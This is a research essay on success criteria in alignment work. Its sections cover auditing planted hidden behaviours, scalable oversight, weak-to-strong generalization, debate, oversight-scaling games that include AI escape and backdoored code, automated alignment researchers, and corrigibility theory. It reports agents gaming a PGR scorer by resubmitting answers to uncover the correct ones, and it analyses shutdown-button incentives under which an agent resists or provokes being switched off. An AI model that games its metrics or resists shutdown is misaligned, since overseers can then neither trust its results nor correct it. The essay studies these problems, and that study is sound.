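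If "most" means more than half, AuditBench gives little evidence that interpretability has reached the goal. Even on the easiest models, agents with white-box tools found the hidden behaviour in an average of 46.9% of runs, and those agents could also talk to the model. Anthropic may have better tools and auditors, so this result isn't conclusive.

In April 2025, Amodei also wrote that he would "bet strongly" that interpretability will be a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, which means by 2030 to 2035. Anthropic could miss its 2027 goal without his forecast being wrong.

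The company has since set and dropped a more modest goal. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), it aimed to use interpretability in its alignment assessments by 1 October 2026 in a way that added "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", and it had moderate confidence in achieving this. Unlike Amodei's wording, the goal requires interpretability to add something that behavioral methods miss, but it contains no equivalent of "most".

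On 19 October 2026, Anthropic retired the goal. Its update reported that all its recent system cards included evidence from interpretability, and that it had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than intended. Including interpretability evidence doesn't prove that the evidence added anything, and the update doesn't say directly whether the company met the interpretability part of the goal. Anthropic (2026) published a new list of goals the same day, with none for interpretability because the company is reconsidering which alignment goals are most effective. Neither document mentions Amodei's target.

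### Planted flaws and natural ones

Audits of planted flaws may overstate how well auditing works if such flaws leave clearer traces than natural ones. The results of Sheshadri and colleagues are consistent with this concern. White-box tools helped only on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. The best black-box tool, which prompts the model to continue raw text, may also have benefited from clearer traces, since it did especially well on models that had learned their behaviour from raw text.

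Planted flaws could also make interpretability look worse than it is. A commenter on Marks's essay argues that current models are bad at hiding information, so auditors can often get the answer by provoking them. The commenter doesn't expect this to work on the systems that worry them most. If so, black-box tools do better today partly because current models are easy to audit. AuditBench only partially supports this argument. On models trained on conversations, the stronger training against confession removed most of the black-box tools' advantage, but white-box tools did no better there.

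Marks proposes adding natural flaws that people have already discovered. For example, an agent could audit the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it was too sycophantic, or look for cheating on tasks in Claude Sonnet 3.7. The 2026 testbed of censored Chinese models also uses a flaw that researchers didn't plant. Natural flaws are a good test of whether tools work outside the laboratory. But these tests can only include flaws that somebody noticed without the audit, and flaws that everyone missed might be harder to find.

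Another commenter would hesitate to call a new model aligned even if audits found every planted flaw, because an advanced system might exploit whatever the auditors couldn't see. This is a strong objection to treating an audit as proof of safety, but it applies much less to Amodei's goal, which is only to find most problems.

### Whether metrics crowd out understanding

Marks wants auditing to become more like other areas of machine learning, where researchers agree on a metric and try to improve it. Auditing researchers would build tools that increase an agent's success on a standard set of tests. He admits those tests weren't ready when he wrote, since there was only one good environment for open-ended audits.

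A critic in the comments disagrees, arguing that nobody can choose the right metric beforehand because great advances change the concepts people use. The critic thinks a bad metric is worse than none because it misleads people, and that physicists after Galileo would have lost most of the progress that followed if they had settled on a metric to improve. A commenter on DeepMind's position similarly argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before inventing them.

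Marks agrees that bad metrics are worse than none, but he wants critics to explain what is wrong with this one. He also argues that a real insight should let people do something they couldn't do before, as atomic physicists showed in 1945 by setting off a nuclear explosion. DeepMind's standard allows for this, because a proxy task can be a prediction that follows from a new explanation. If researchers can't name any result that would count against their work, nobody can tell a slow success from a failure, even though the critic may well be right about how the largest discoveries happen.

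A more sympathetic commenter objects to the kind of number Marks prefers. The commenter expects a technique to work nearly always or hardly ever on any particular flaw, so raising an agent's success rate from 50% to 60% matters less than finding a tool that solves a case nobody could solve before. In one example from AuditBench, a set of models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the models, and none of the white-box tools helped. When another tool made the models write the user's messages, they invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with weaker training against confession. If most flaws are like this, an average success rate is a poor measure of progress, and a success condition for auditing should list the kinds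 of flaw that auditors must be able to find.

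## Scalable oversight and the recovered performance gap

Researchers can check an auditor's guesses about a flaw they planted, but people supervising a very capable model will often have no known answers to check its work against. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Its supervisors could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, or even whether it is safe to run. Scalable oversight is meant to give such a model reliable feedback anyway.

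The same difficulty makes it hard to measure whether the research is succeeding, because people who can't tell good answers from bad ones can't count the bad ones that a new method lets through. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People can tell whether a picture contains a bus, for example, even though nobody can write down exact rules for it. But when people decide what a dozen experiments imply about a model's honesty, they may all make the same mistake, and their approval then shows only that they found the answer convincing.

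### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), suggested working on tasks that some people can check and others can't. The model's ability lies between that of the two groups, so she called the method sandwiching. The less capable group must get the model to perform as well as the more capable group would, without that group's help. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a doctor or a textbook. Doctors would then evaluate the advice.

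*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a research programme with two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work on the model until they are convinced that it performs well. The experts then check the result, and in the outer loop the researchers improve the technique and start again. The aim is a technique that non-experts can use confidently and correctly on the first attempt, without experts checking their results, on many kinds of task and with increasingly capable models. This success condition is demanding because the non-experts must be right and also know when they are right.

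Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which people answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant. Some questions came from specialised exams. Others were about a 5,000-word story, with a five-minute limit so that nobody had time to read it all.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
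| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than the people or the model alone, though not as well as the experts. But they were overconfident. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, their combined vote had the highest possible confidence, 99%, but was right on only 81% of those. Bowman and colleagues report that participants sometimes accepted false claims because the model made them sound plausible. So the experiment met neither half of the condition, although it was only meant to show that such experiments are possible.

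The experiment was also easier than the real problem. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. The researchers excluded one person from each group of five for scoring too high unaided (84% and 89%). Excluding them makes sense if the participants are supposed to be non-experts, but as the researchers acknowledge, it also makes it harder to notice cases where the model's help is useless.

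A commenter on Cotra's essay pointed out that sandwiching is an old problem. For example, a business owner who knows what they want but not the law has to get a good contract from a lawyer who knows the law but not what the owner wants. The commenter thinks nobody has found a good solution after centuries of practice, and expects an owner who is also a legal expert to get a much better contract.

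Sandwiching stops working as a test once a model is better than every expert. Cotra tentatively suggests that a technique that has worked in several subjects, and for people at several levels of ability, has a good chance of still working when the model becomes slightly better than the best humans. This argument is reasonable for a small improvement but much weaker for a large one. It is also much weaker for a model that behaves well only while it expects people to check, and Cotra says she is very uncertain how much sandwiching work would help with such a model.

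### Weak-to-strong generalization

Experiments with people are slow. Burns and colleagues, who belonged to OpenAI's Superalignment team, replaced the human supervisor with a small language model and asked how much a larger model could learn from it. Their experiment has three steps:

1. They train the small model on correct answers. This is the weak supervisor.
2. They train the large model on the weak supervisor's answers, mistakes included.
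3. They train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the strong ceiling.

They then calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (trained strong model − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, and the large model gets 80% when trained on correct answers (the strong ceiling). If the large model gets 72% when trained on the weak supervisor's answers instead, it has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the large model does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

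A large model can outperform the supervisor whose labels it is trained on. It has already learned a lot from its earlier training, so the labels only have to indicate which task to do. But it could instead learn to copy the supervisor's mistakes, which is how ARC's human simulator fails.

When a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap. It recovered nearly 80% when training also rewarded it for being confident in its own predictions. The results were much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is discouraging because reward models have to do this.

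Burns and colleagues note two ways their experiment may be too easy. A future model will probably be very good at predicting what humans would say, so it may imitate its supervisors' errors more readily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. GPT-4's training data also included a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks well. Superhuman abilities may be harder to draw out because no person can write text that demonstrates them.

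### What PGR leaves out

Anyone deciding whether to use the model needs to know its error rate, which PGR does not give. In the worked example, PGR is 0.6 and the large model gets 28% of the questions wrong. If the weak supervisor scored 96%, the ceiling were 98% and the large model scored 97.2%, PGR would also be 0.6, but the model would get only 2.8% wrong.

PGR also counts harmless and dangerous errors equally. A model that misjudges the tone of film reviews gets the same score as one that approves malicious code if they make the same number of mistakes. The second model's errors might even be concentrated in the cases that fool its supervisor, which are the ones scalable oversight is meant to catch.

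When the gap is small, the ratio can also exaggerate an improvement. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), a new method raised PGR on school maths problems from 7% to 120%, while accuracy rose from 75.2% to 81.5%. These figures imply that the supervisor and the ceiling were less than six points apart. A PGR above 100% also means that the student beat its supposed ceiling, so training on correct answers had not brought out the model's full ability. The weak model can even score higher than the strong ceiling. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), one weak model scored 89.4% on an ethics test where the strong ceiling was 86.5%, and the researchers treated PGR as invalid.

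The most serious limitation of PGR is that it requires known correct answers, both to train the ceiling model and to mark all three models. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that nobody will have those answers for superhuman tasks that people cannot evaluate. Researchers can therefore calculate PGR only on proxy tasks, not on the tasks the research is meant for.

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) uses another ratio that is more useful when developers have a few correct labels. It divides the error rate of a strong model trained only on those labels by the error rate of a strong model trained on weak supervision. If the first model gets 24% wrong and the second 28%, the ratio is about 0.86. Since this is below 1, developers would do better to train on the correct labels, even though the second model has a PGR of 0.6. This ratio also requires a test set with known answers.

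### What debate has to achieve

Debate is instead meant to help the judge find the right answer. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 and gave it a mathematical success condition. Debate is a zero-sum game, and the method succeeds if the honest answer wins at equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by changing strategy.

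Suppose the debaters disagree about whether White can force a win in a board game. One names White's best move, the other names a reply, and they continue until the judge only has to look at a finished game. Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can check only short arguments could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But perfect play may require far more computation than any real debater has.

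Later work therefore examines whether the honest debater can win with limited computation. In the usual recursive version, debater A breaks a question into subquestions and answers them, and debater B chooses one answer to challenge. If A is dishonest, it can sometimes arrange the subquestions into an obfuscated argument, in which one answer is wrong but neither debater can feasibly identify it. B may then lose even if it knows that A's conclusion is false.

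*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has B estimate the probability that each of A's answers is right, instead of pointing to a wrong one. If A gives 100 answers and B knows that one is wrong but not which, B can give each a 99% probability of being right. Those estimates allow for one mistake, so A has not established the conclusion. A can challenge an estimate as too high or too low, but can't win the challenge without knowing where the mistake is.

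The new success condition is that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest one. This is much closer to what real systems could do, but it covers only stable arguments, roughly those whose conclusions would not be overturned by small errors in B's estimates. An honest debater is not guaranteed to win with an argument that fails if any one of its 100 steps is slightly doubtful.

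None of this improves the judge's own judgment. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, point out that existing methods assume one person can give a clear and correct verdict on each subquestion. That is easy for a finished board game, but harder when the subquestion is how much an experiment on a model organism reveals about the next model, because experts disagree. Dividing a question still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question whether this holds for the hard parts of alignment research.

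Even correct verdicts on every part may be difficult to combine. If ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing a dangerous flaw, and they are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand. If they all depend on the same mistaken assumption, that chance could be as high as 50%. Bowkis and colleagues argue that no existing oversight method handles this problem satisfactorily.

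### Weak judges and growing gaps

Experiments can test what the theorems assume about judges. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had strong models debate questions about a story that the judge could not read. Weaker models acting as judges picked the right one of two answers 76% of the time, compared with 48% without a debate. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without. However, these judges mainly lacked information, which the debaters could supply by quoting the story. A judge who has all the information but can't follow the reasoning is a harder case. Zachary Kenton and colleagues got mixed results on tasks where the judge could see everything.

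Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight changes as the overseen model becomes more capable than its overseer. They had language models of different abilities play four games in which one side tries to escape oversight and the other tries to prevent it. They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and its opponent's is H, then

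chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer has a 50% chance of winning against a model with an equal rating, and wins about one game in 11 against a model rated 400 points higher. Each model also has a general rating, taken from a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. The researchers measured how a model's skill in each game increased with its general rating, then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model's general rating was 400 points higher than the overseer's.

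| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly the killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate did best because more capable judges made better decisions, while more capable debaters were hardly any better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, the attackers improved faster than the overseers, mainly because stronger attackers broke fewer of the programs they tampered with. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot.

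Oversight can be done in stages, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every check must succeed. If three independent checks each succeed 80% of the time, all three succeed only about 51% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game and found that success rates fell as the final system became stronger.

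These numbers are much more useful in a success condition than "the weak can supervise the strong", because they specify how weak and how strong. They are also very low. Engels and colleagues compare oversight with aviation, where US rules allow fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours, whereas a coin toss would pick the right side of a debate half the time. But the exact figures are uncertain, because popularity with chatbot users is a rough measure of capability and a model playing an escape game is not really trying to escape. On one set of yes-or-no questions, more capable judges hardly did better. The games also leave out the possibility that two advanced debaters cooperate to deceive the judge.

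### Automated researchers and PGR

A program can calculate PGR in seconds, so AI agents can try to raise it without human supervision. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this at Anthropic, in which a small model supervised one eight times its size on judging chatbot answers. The team first spent seven days adjusting four existing methods by hand and reached a PGR of 0.23 with the best one. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, which the team calls automated alignment researchers, then worked in parallel, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results. They reached 0.97 after five days (800 hours of combined work), at a cost of about $18,000.

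The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 with only one pair of models and one kind of data, so the result does not show that the problem is nearly solved. Their best method also worked on maths and programming questions, while another good method worked on maths but failed on programming. The researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, and it improved the score by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that they applied it badly and that a better version might work.

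The agents also cheated, in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. The scoring program gave them their PGR but hid the correct answers. Some agents changed their answer to one question, resubmitted everything and checked whether the score had gone up, which revealed the correct answer. Others retrained a model many times with different random settings and kept the version that happened to score highest. On maths, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the right one. On programming, they ran the code to see if it worked.

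The experiment was meant to show how a strong model can learn from a weak supervisor, and an agent that checks code by running it needs neither of them. Running the code, though good practice elsewhere, raised PGR here without teaching anybody more about weak supervision. This is another case of Goodhart's law, and the usual remedies didn't help much. Limiting the number of submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was extremely low, about ten in hundreds of hours. Some of the shortcuts also passed tests on harder questions of the same kind. Wen and colleagues conclude that researchers should test the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

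### Mitigating listed failures

A second Anthropic project followed that advice. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to reduce in small models, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. For each failure, the agents tried to raise a model's scores on three to five public benchmarks. The measure resembles PGR:

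share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A perfect score replaces the strong ceiling, so nobody has to train a ceiling model. The researchers combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

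The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for flattery) and 96% (for cheating on a stated goal). On all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the improvements carried over to larger models. Most also appeared in Petri, an automated audit in which an AI system holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But when agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This is good evidence that a measure can remain valid after it becomes a target if it has several different parts and the researchers withhold another test from the agents.

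Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. They excluded these attempts, but warn that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. The agents also did better than 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to suggest a method. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers submitted an idea once and could not revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

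The project's most ambitious experiment had weaker protection against Goodhart's law. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the gap, close to the released model's 72%. But the 65% is measured by Petri score, which the agent was optimising. The researchers rejected methods that made the model more likely to recognise a test, which rules out one way of scoring well without behaving well. The result would be more convincing if the model had also improved on an audit that the agent was not optimising.

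All these results are about failures that somebody has already noticed and built a benchmark for. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they haven't tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about research whose results no benchmark can verify, so a person has to judge them. Training agents to win people's approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. If agents later design the measures as well, a flaw in one would affect every study that relies on it.

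To test agents on this harder kind of research, Bowkis and colleagues suggest returning to tasks that experts can check and non-experts can't, or using research problems that people have solved since the agents' training data ended. Both provide a trusted answer to mark against, as long as the agents can't query the marking as freely as they did in the PGR experiment.

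## Agent foundations and success by theorem

Agent foundations researchers try to prove results about agents, meaning systems that choose actions in pursuit of goals. Anyone with the right training can check a proof, whereas scoring a model on a benchmark requires somebody to already know the answers. The researchers want exact accounts of what an agent is, what it means for one to have a goal, how it should reason about facts it hasn't had time to work out, and what would make it accept correction from people.

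The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published its first agenda of this kind in 2014. Much of it concerns what MIRI calls embedded agency. An AI system acting in the real world is part of that world and far smaller than it, whereas a Go program is separate from its board, which is simple enough to represent exactly. The AI system also has to reason about itself, and some of its parts may work against others.

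### Deconfusion

MIRI's aim in studying these problems was "deconfusion", which Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, describes as reaching the point where people can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". MIRI did not expect the solutions to tell anyone directly how to build a safe system. One of Soares's examples is infinity. If 8 plus infinity is still infinity, then subtracting infinity from both sides seems to show that 8 equals 0. This confused even the best mathematicians of 1700, but a student today can avoid the confusion by learning the better concepts that later mathematicians worked out.

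Soares, who led MIRI at the time, was still confused about what it means for an AI system to reason about the real world. The Go program AlphaGo considers only a board, so nobody needs to fear that it will take over the world, however much computing power it gets. A hunter-gatherer who thinks the forest is full of spirits is reasoning about the real world, though mistakenly. Soares couldn't say exactly how the two differ, and he thought this kept him from stating part of the alignment problem precisely.

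It is hard to test whether deconfusion has happened. Soares admitted that people had to judge MIRI's progress mostly by abstract arguments, with little support from practical demonstrations. He also observed that the answer to a confusion usually sounds obvious once stated, so it doesn't look like much of a result. People can also mistakenly feel that they understand something. Mathematicians have used the modern concepts of infinity for more than a century, which is good evidence that the earlier confusion about infinity is gone, but a new concept of agency has no such record.

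Soares also announced that MIRI would keep most new results private by default, partly because they might help people build more capable AI. This may have been prudent, but it left outsiders with even less of MIRI's work to judge.

### The logical induction criterion

MIRI's work on logical uncertainty produced a result that outsiders could check. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that a person could in principle work out, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit might sensibly give this a probability of 10%. But probability theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then in formal logic every statement implies that it is, including "1 + 1 = 2". Anyone who follows the rule must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it, so the theory doesn't allow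 the 10% estimate.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, wanted a theory for such a person. They noted that it was unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution, so they began with 17 desirable properties that earlier writers had proposed. One is calibration, which means that about 30% of the statements a reasoner considers 30% likely should be true.

The criterion in "Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives a statement a probability of 50% must buy and sell shares in that statement at 50 cents. A slow process publishes new theorems each day.

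Suppose the reasoner keeps the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader never has more than $5 at risk. By day 1,000 it has made $500, and its profit keeps growing without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues say such a trader *exploits* the market. To test for this, they value the trader's total holdings each day in every possible world that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. The trader exploits the market if these values have a lower limit but no upper limit.

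A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. "Efficiently computable" means that the time a trader needs to choose its trades for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

Prices could still run into a paradox. Consider the statement "The price of this statement is below 50 cents". The statement is true at any price below 50 cents, so traders should buy, and false at 50 cents or more, so they should sell. If a trader switches abruptly from buying to selling, it will trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change gradually with the price, which guarantees that at some price in between it neither buys nor sells.

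This also gave them an algorithm, which combines more and more traders into one "supertrader" and sets prices that the supertrader cannot exploit. They proved that the algorithm meets the criterion. They had designed it to have only two of the 17 properties, computability and resistance to exploitation in practice, but proved that ten more follow, including calibration.

The algorithm lacks three other desired properties. It does not run efficiently, concentrate on whatever matters for a decision, or become certain of a general rule once it has seen every example. No computable method can combine that certainty with full consistency in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues consider it unclear whether the algorithm has the last two properties, which concern reasoning from false mathematical assumptions and giving a new theory credit for explaining old evidence.

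### Whether logical induction was a success for alignment

The technical success is hard to dispute, because the criterion is exact and the proof is public. But proving that an algorithm meets a criterion can't show that the criterion was the right one. Garrabrant and colleagues defend theirs by showing that many good properties follow from it, just as a similar rule against exploitation supports ordinary probability theory. That is good evidence, since they did not build those ten properties in. Still, they claim to have captured only part of good reasoning about logic. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account, also presents logical induction as a partial solution.

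Soares counts logical induction as a success for alignment too. It provides a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody could write down a few years earlier. He thinks advanced AI systems might well use probabilities in mathematics, so the theory gives at least a hint of how they could reason. One of the ten properties also seems relevant to safety. A logical inductor learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, and a system that rewrites itself would need some basis for trusting what it will become.

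"Logical Induction" calls its own algorithm "ultimately impractical". The algorithm's good properties appear only in the long run, and the paper can't give a useful limit on how long that is. Soares concedes that machine learning researchers don't use logical induction, though he says they were never supposed to. He quotes Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, as saying that without the concept of deconfusion she would find MIRI's efforts "mostly inane", and she gives its excitement about logical induction as an example. The criterion also doesn't constrain an AI system's goals, and a system that wanted to seize power would benefit from well-calibrated beliefs as much as a harmless one would.

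The sceptics seem to be right about safety so far. Soares describes people who became less confused, but he doesn't name a system that became safer or a developer who made a different decision as a result. The theorem could still be a necessary step towards something useful, but its proof is no evidence of that. The same would be true of a proof of ARC's matching sampling principle.

### The corrigibility desiderata

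MIRI's work on correction is much closer to a safety problem. An agent that maximises almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can usually achieve more if it keeps running. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it despite this incentive. They considered an approach's failure to produce corrigible agents reason enough to abandon it.

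"Corrigibility" (2015) aims for an agent with no reason to resist its creators or mislead people, rather than one that would like to resist but can't. It compares the latter to trying to fix a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil. Penalising deception has the same flaw, because it gives the agent a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the penalty doesn't cover.

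To make the problem manageable, they studied an agent with a shutdown button. The agent has a normal goal, U_N, which its programmers may have specified badly, and a shutdown goal, U_S, which rewards it for shutting down. The task is to combine the two goals into one that meets five desiderata. The table shows how well their main proposal, utility indifference, meets them.

| | What the combined goal must do | Utility indifference |
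|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make the agent shut down if someone presses the button | Met |
| 2 | Give it no reason to prevent the press | Failed |
| 3 | Give it no reason to press the button itself or cause someone else to | Failed |
| 4 | Make it build new agents only if they also obey shutdown commands | Failed |
| 5 | Otherwise make it pursue its normal goal | Met, but with bad side effects |

A simpler proposal is to give the agent a fixed reward for shutting down. If it expects 10 points from its normal work and 2 from shutting down, it will try to stop people from pressing the shutdown button. If shutting down is worth 20, it will try to get switched off, perhaps by alarming people into pressing the button.

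Utility indifference, which Soares and colleagues adapted from an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, adjusts the reward so that the agent expects the same amount either way. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets U_N. If somebody does, it gets U_S + f(a), where a is the action it took beforehand and

f(a) = E[U_N, given a and no press] − E[U_S, given a and a press]

E stands for the expected value. The correction cancels what the agent expects from shutting down and replaces it with what it would expect if nobody pressed the button. As a result, the agent chooses its first action as if it were certain that nobody would press it. This leads to a strange failure:

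1. A coin is about to land. The agent's normal goal gives it 10 points for heads and 0 for tails.
2. The agent can simply watch. If nobody presses the button, heads and tails are equally likely, so it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 points.
3. It can instead build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. Now the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected score given no press is 10.
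4. The correction makes a press worth 10 points as well.
5. Since 10 is more than 5, the agent builds the arm, and half the time it shuts itself down.

The arm doesn't change the coin, so the agent has made no progress towards its normal goal, and it has violated desideratum 3. An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit itself to doing damage whenever it had bad luck, so that people would switch it off. It would also have a reason to stop people from pressing the button after good luck, which violates desideratum 2.

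Desideratum 4 fails for a related reason. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery, and making the machines stop when someone presses the button would take slightly more work. The agent won't do that work, however dangerous the machines would be after a shutdown, because the correction compensates it for any loss under U_S. Soares and colleagues thought the coin problem might be solvable, but this one seemed harder to fix because compensation is central to the method.

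They also found that the desiderata were imprecise. An agent that will accept no cost to preserve its shutdown behaviour fails desideratum 4, but one that will accept any cost might spend its resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down instead of pursuing its normal goal. They did not know how much cost an agent should accept. A clear counterexample was enough to reject a proposal, but nobody could have proved that a proposal succeeded without first deciding what the fourth and fifth desiderata required.

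### A claimed solution in 2026

Eleven years later, Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* claimed the first complete formal solution. In his model, an AI assistant can act immediately, propose an action and wait for a person's approval, or shut itself down. It has five separate goals: wait for the person, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do its task. Nayebi weights them so the task can never outweigh the four safety goals.

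This settles how much the assistant should sacrifice for the off switch. It also answers the worry about endless checking, because the assistant loses points for either raising or lowering the chance that the switch works. Nayebi proves that the best policy in a single round is always to wait for approval. For longer games, he bounds the probability of a violation when the assistant has learned its goals slightly wrong.

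Nayebi's proof depends heavily on what he puts into the model. Under the most important goal, the assistant gains a point for waiting and loses one for doing anything else, so unsurprisingly the best policy is to wait. New agents are corrigible because the action that creates them is defined to copy the goals. The difficult part in practice would be training a network to have those goals, and Nayebi says his result is not a ready-made solution for current language models.

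Nayebi also proves that being corrigible and beneficial are logically independent. For example, an assistant could always wait for approval and still do harm on balance if the person approves harmful actions. He can guarantee a benefit in the single-round game only by assuming, among other things, that the person switches the assistant off whenever its action would be worse on average than shutting down. If a hacker has altered an agent, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever violate the conditions, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible. So even if every proof is correct, Nayebi has met the 2015 desiderata only in a model and only as he translated them into mathematics.

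### Natural latents

John Wentworth and David Lorell have a more recent formal criterion, for when two agents with different pictures of the world must share a concept. This matters for eliciting latent knowledge, where the hardest cases are those in which an AI's concepts may not match human ones. A latent is a quantity that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. For two sets of observations, X and Y, a latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

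- Mediation: once the agent knows the latent, X tells it nothing more about Y.
- Redundancy: the agent can work out the latent from X alone, and also from Y alone.

For example, suppose someone tosses a bent coin in two long series. Anyone who knows the coin's bias learns nothing about the second series from the first, and either series alone is enough to estimate the bias closely. The bias is therefore at least approximately a natural latent.

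Now suppose a second agent makes the same predictions but explains them with a different latent that also satisfies mediation, so X and Y are independent given that latent. The first agent's latent can be calculated from X alone or Y alone, with the same result. Two independent quantities that always agree must be constant, so the first agent's latent cannot vary once the second's is fixed. The second latent therefore determines the first, and a translation from the second to the first exists.

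In work published in 2025, Wentworth and Lorell showed that the result holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. That makes it more useful than a theorem that requires an exact fit, since real concepts will rarely fit exactly. But the theorem applies only after somebody has found a natural latent. It doesn't show that "honesty" or "human control" is one, or locate the corresponding concept in a trained network. Researchers could meet this criterion for many simple quantities without being able to translate the concepts that matter most for safety.

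### Newton, Darwin and the need for milestones

Defenders of foundational research can reply that it is too early to ask what the research is for. The commenter who invoked Newton and Darwin against DeepMind's pragmatic approach also objects to considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. On this view, researchers who demand a route to impact from every project will miss the discoveries that matter most. Soares makes a similar point about probability theory, which cannot classify pictures of cats by itself but was central to developing the systems that can.

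Curiosity-driven research that is going nowhere can look the same from outside as research that will succeed. Newton spent years on alchemy as well as mechanics, and he could not have named the applications of either in advance. Judging curiosity-driven research by his mechanics alone leaves out the failures. DeepMind's team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and wants some people to do it, but argues that the hard part is working out which ideas deserve perseverance.

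A theory can have milestones without having applications, though. Newton showed that his laws explained the orbits of the planets long before engineers had much use for the laws. Researchers in agent foundations can set similar milestones by stating a problem publicly and later solving it. Soares reported in 2018 that he had solved the original version of MIRI's "tiling agents" problem, which is how an agent could justify trusting a successor that reasons as it does. That would be a fair milestone, since the problem was in the 2014 agenda, but he had not yet published the solution.

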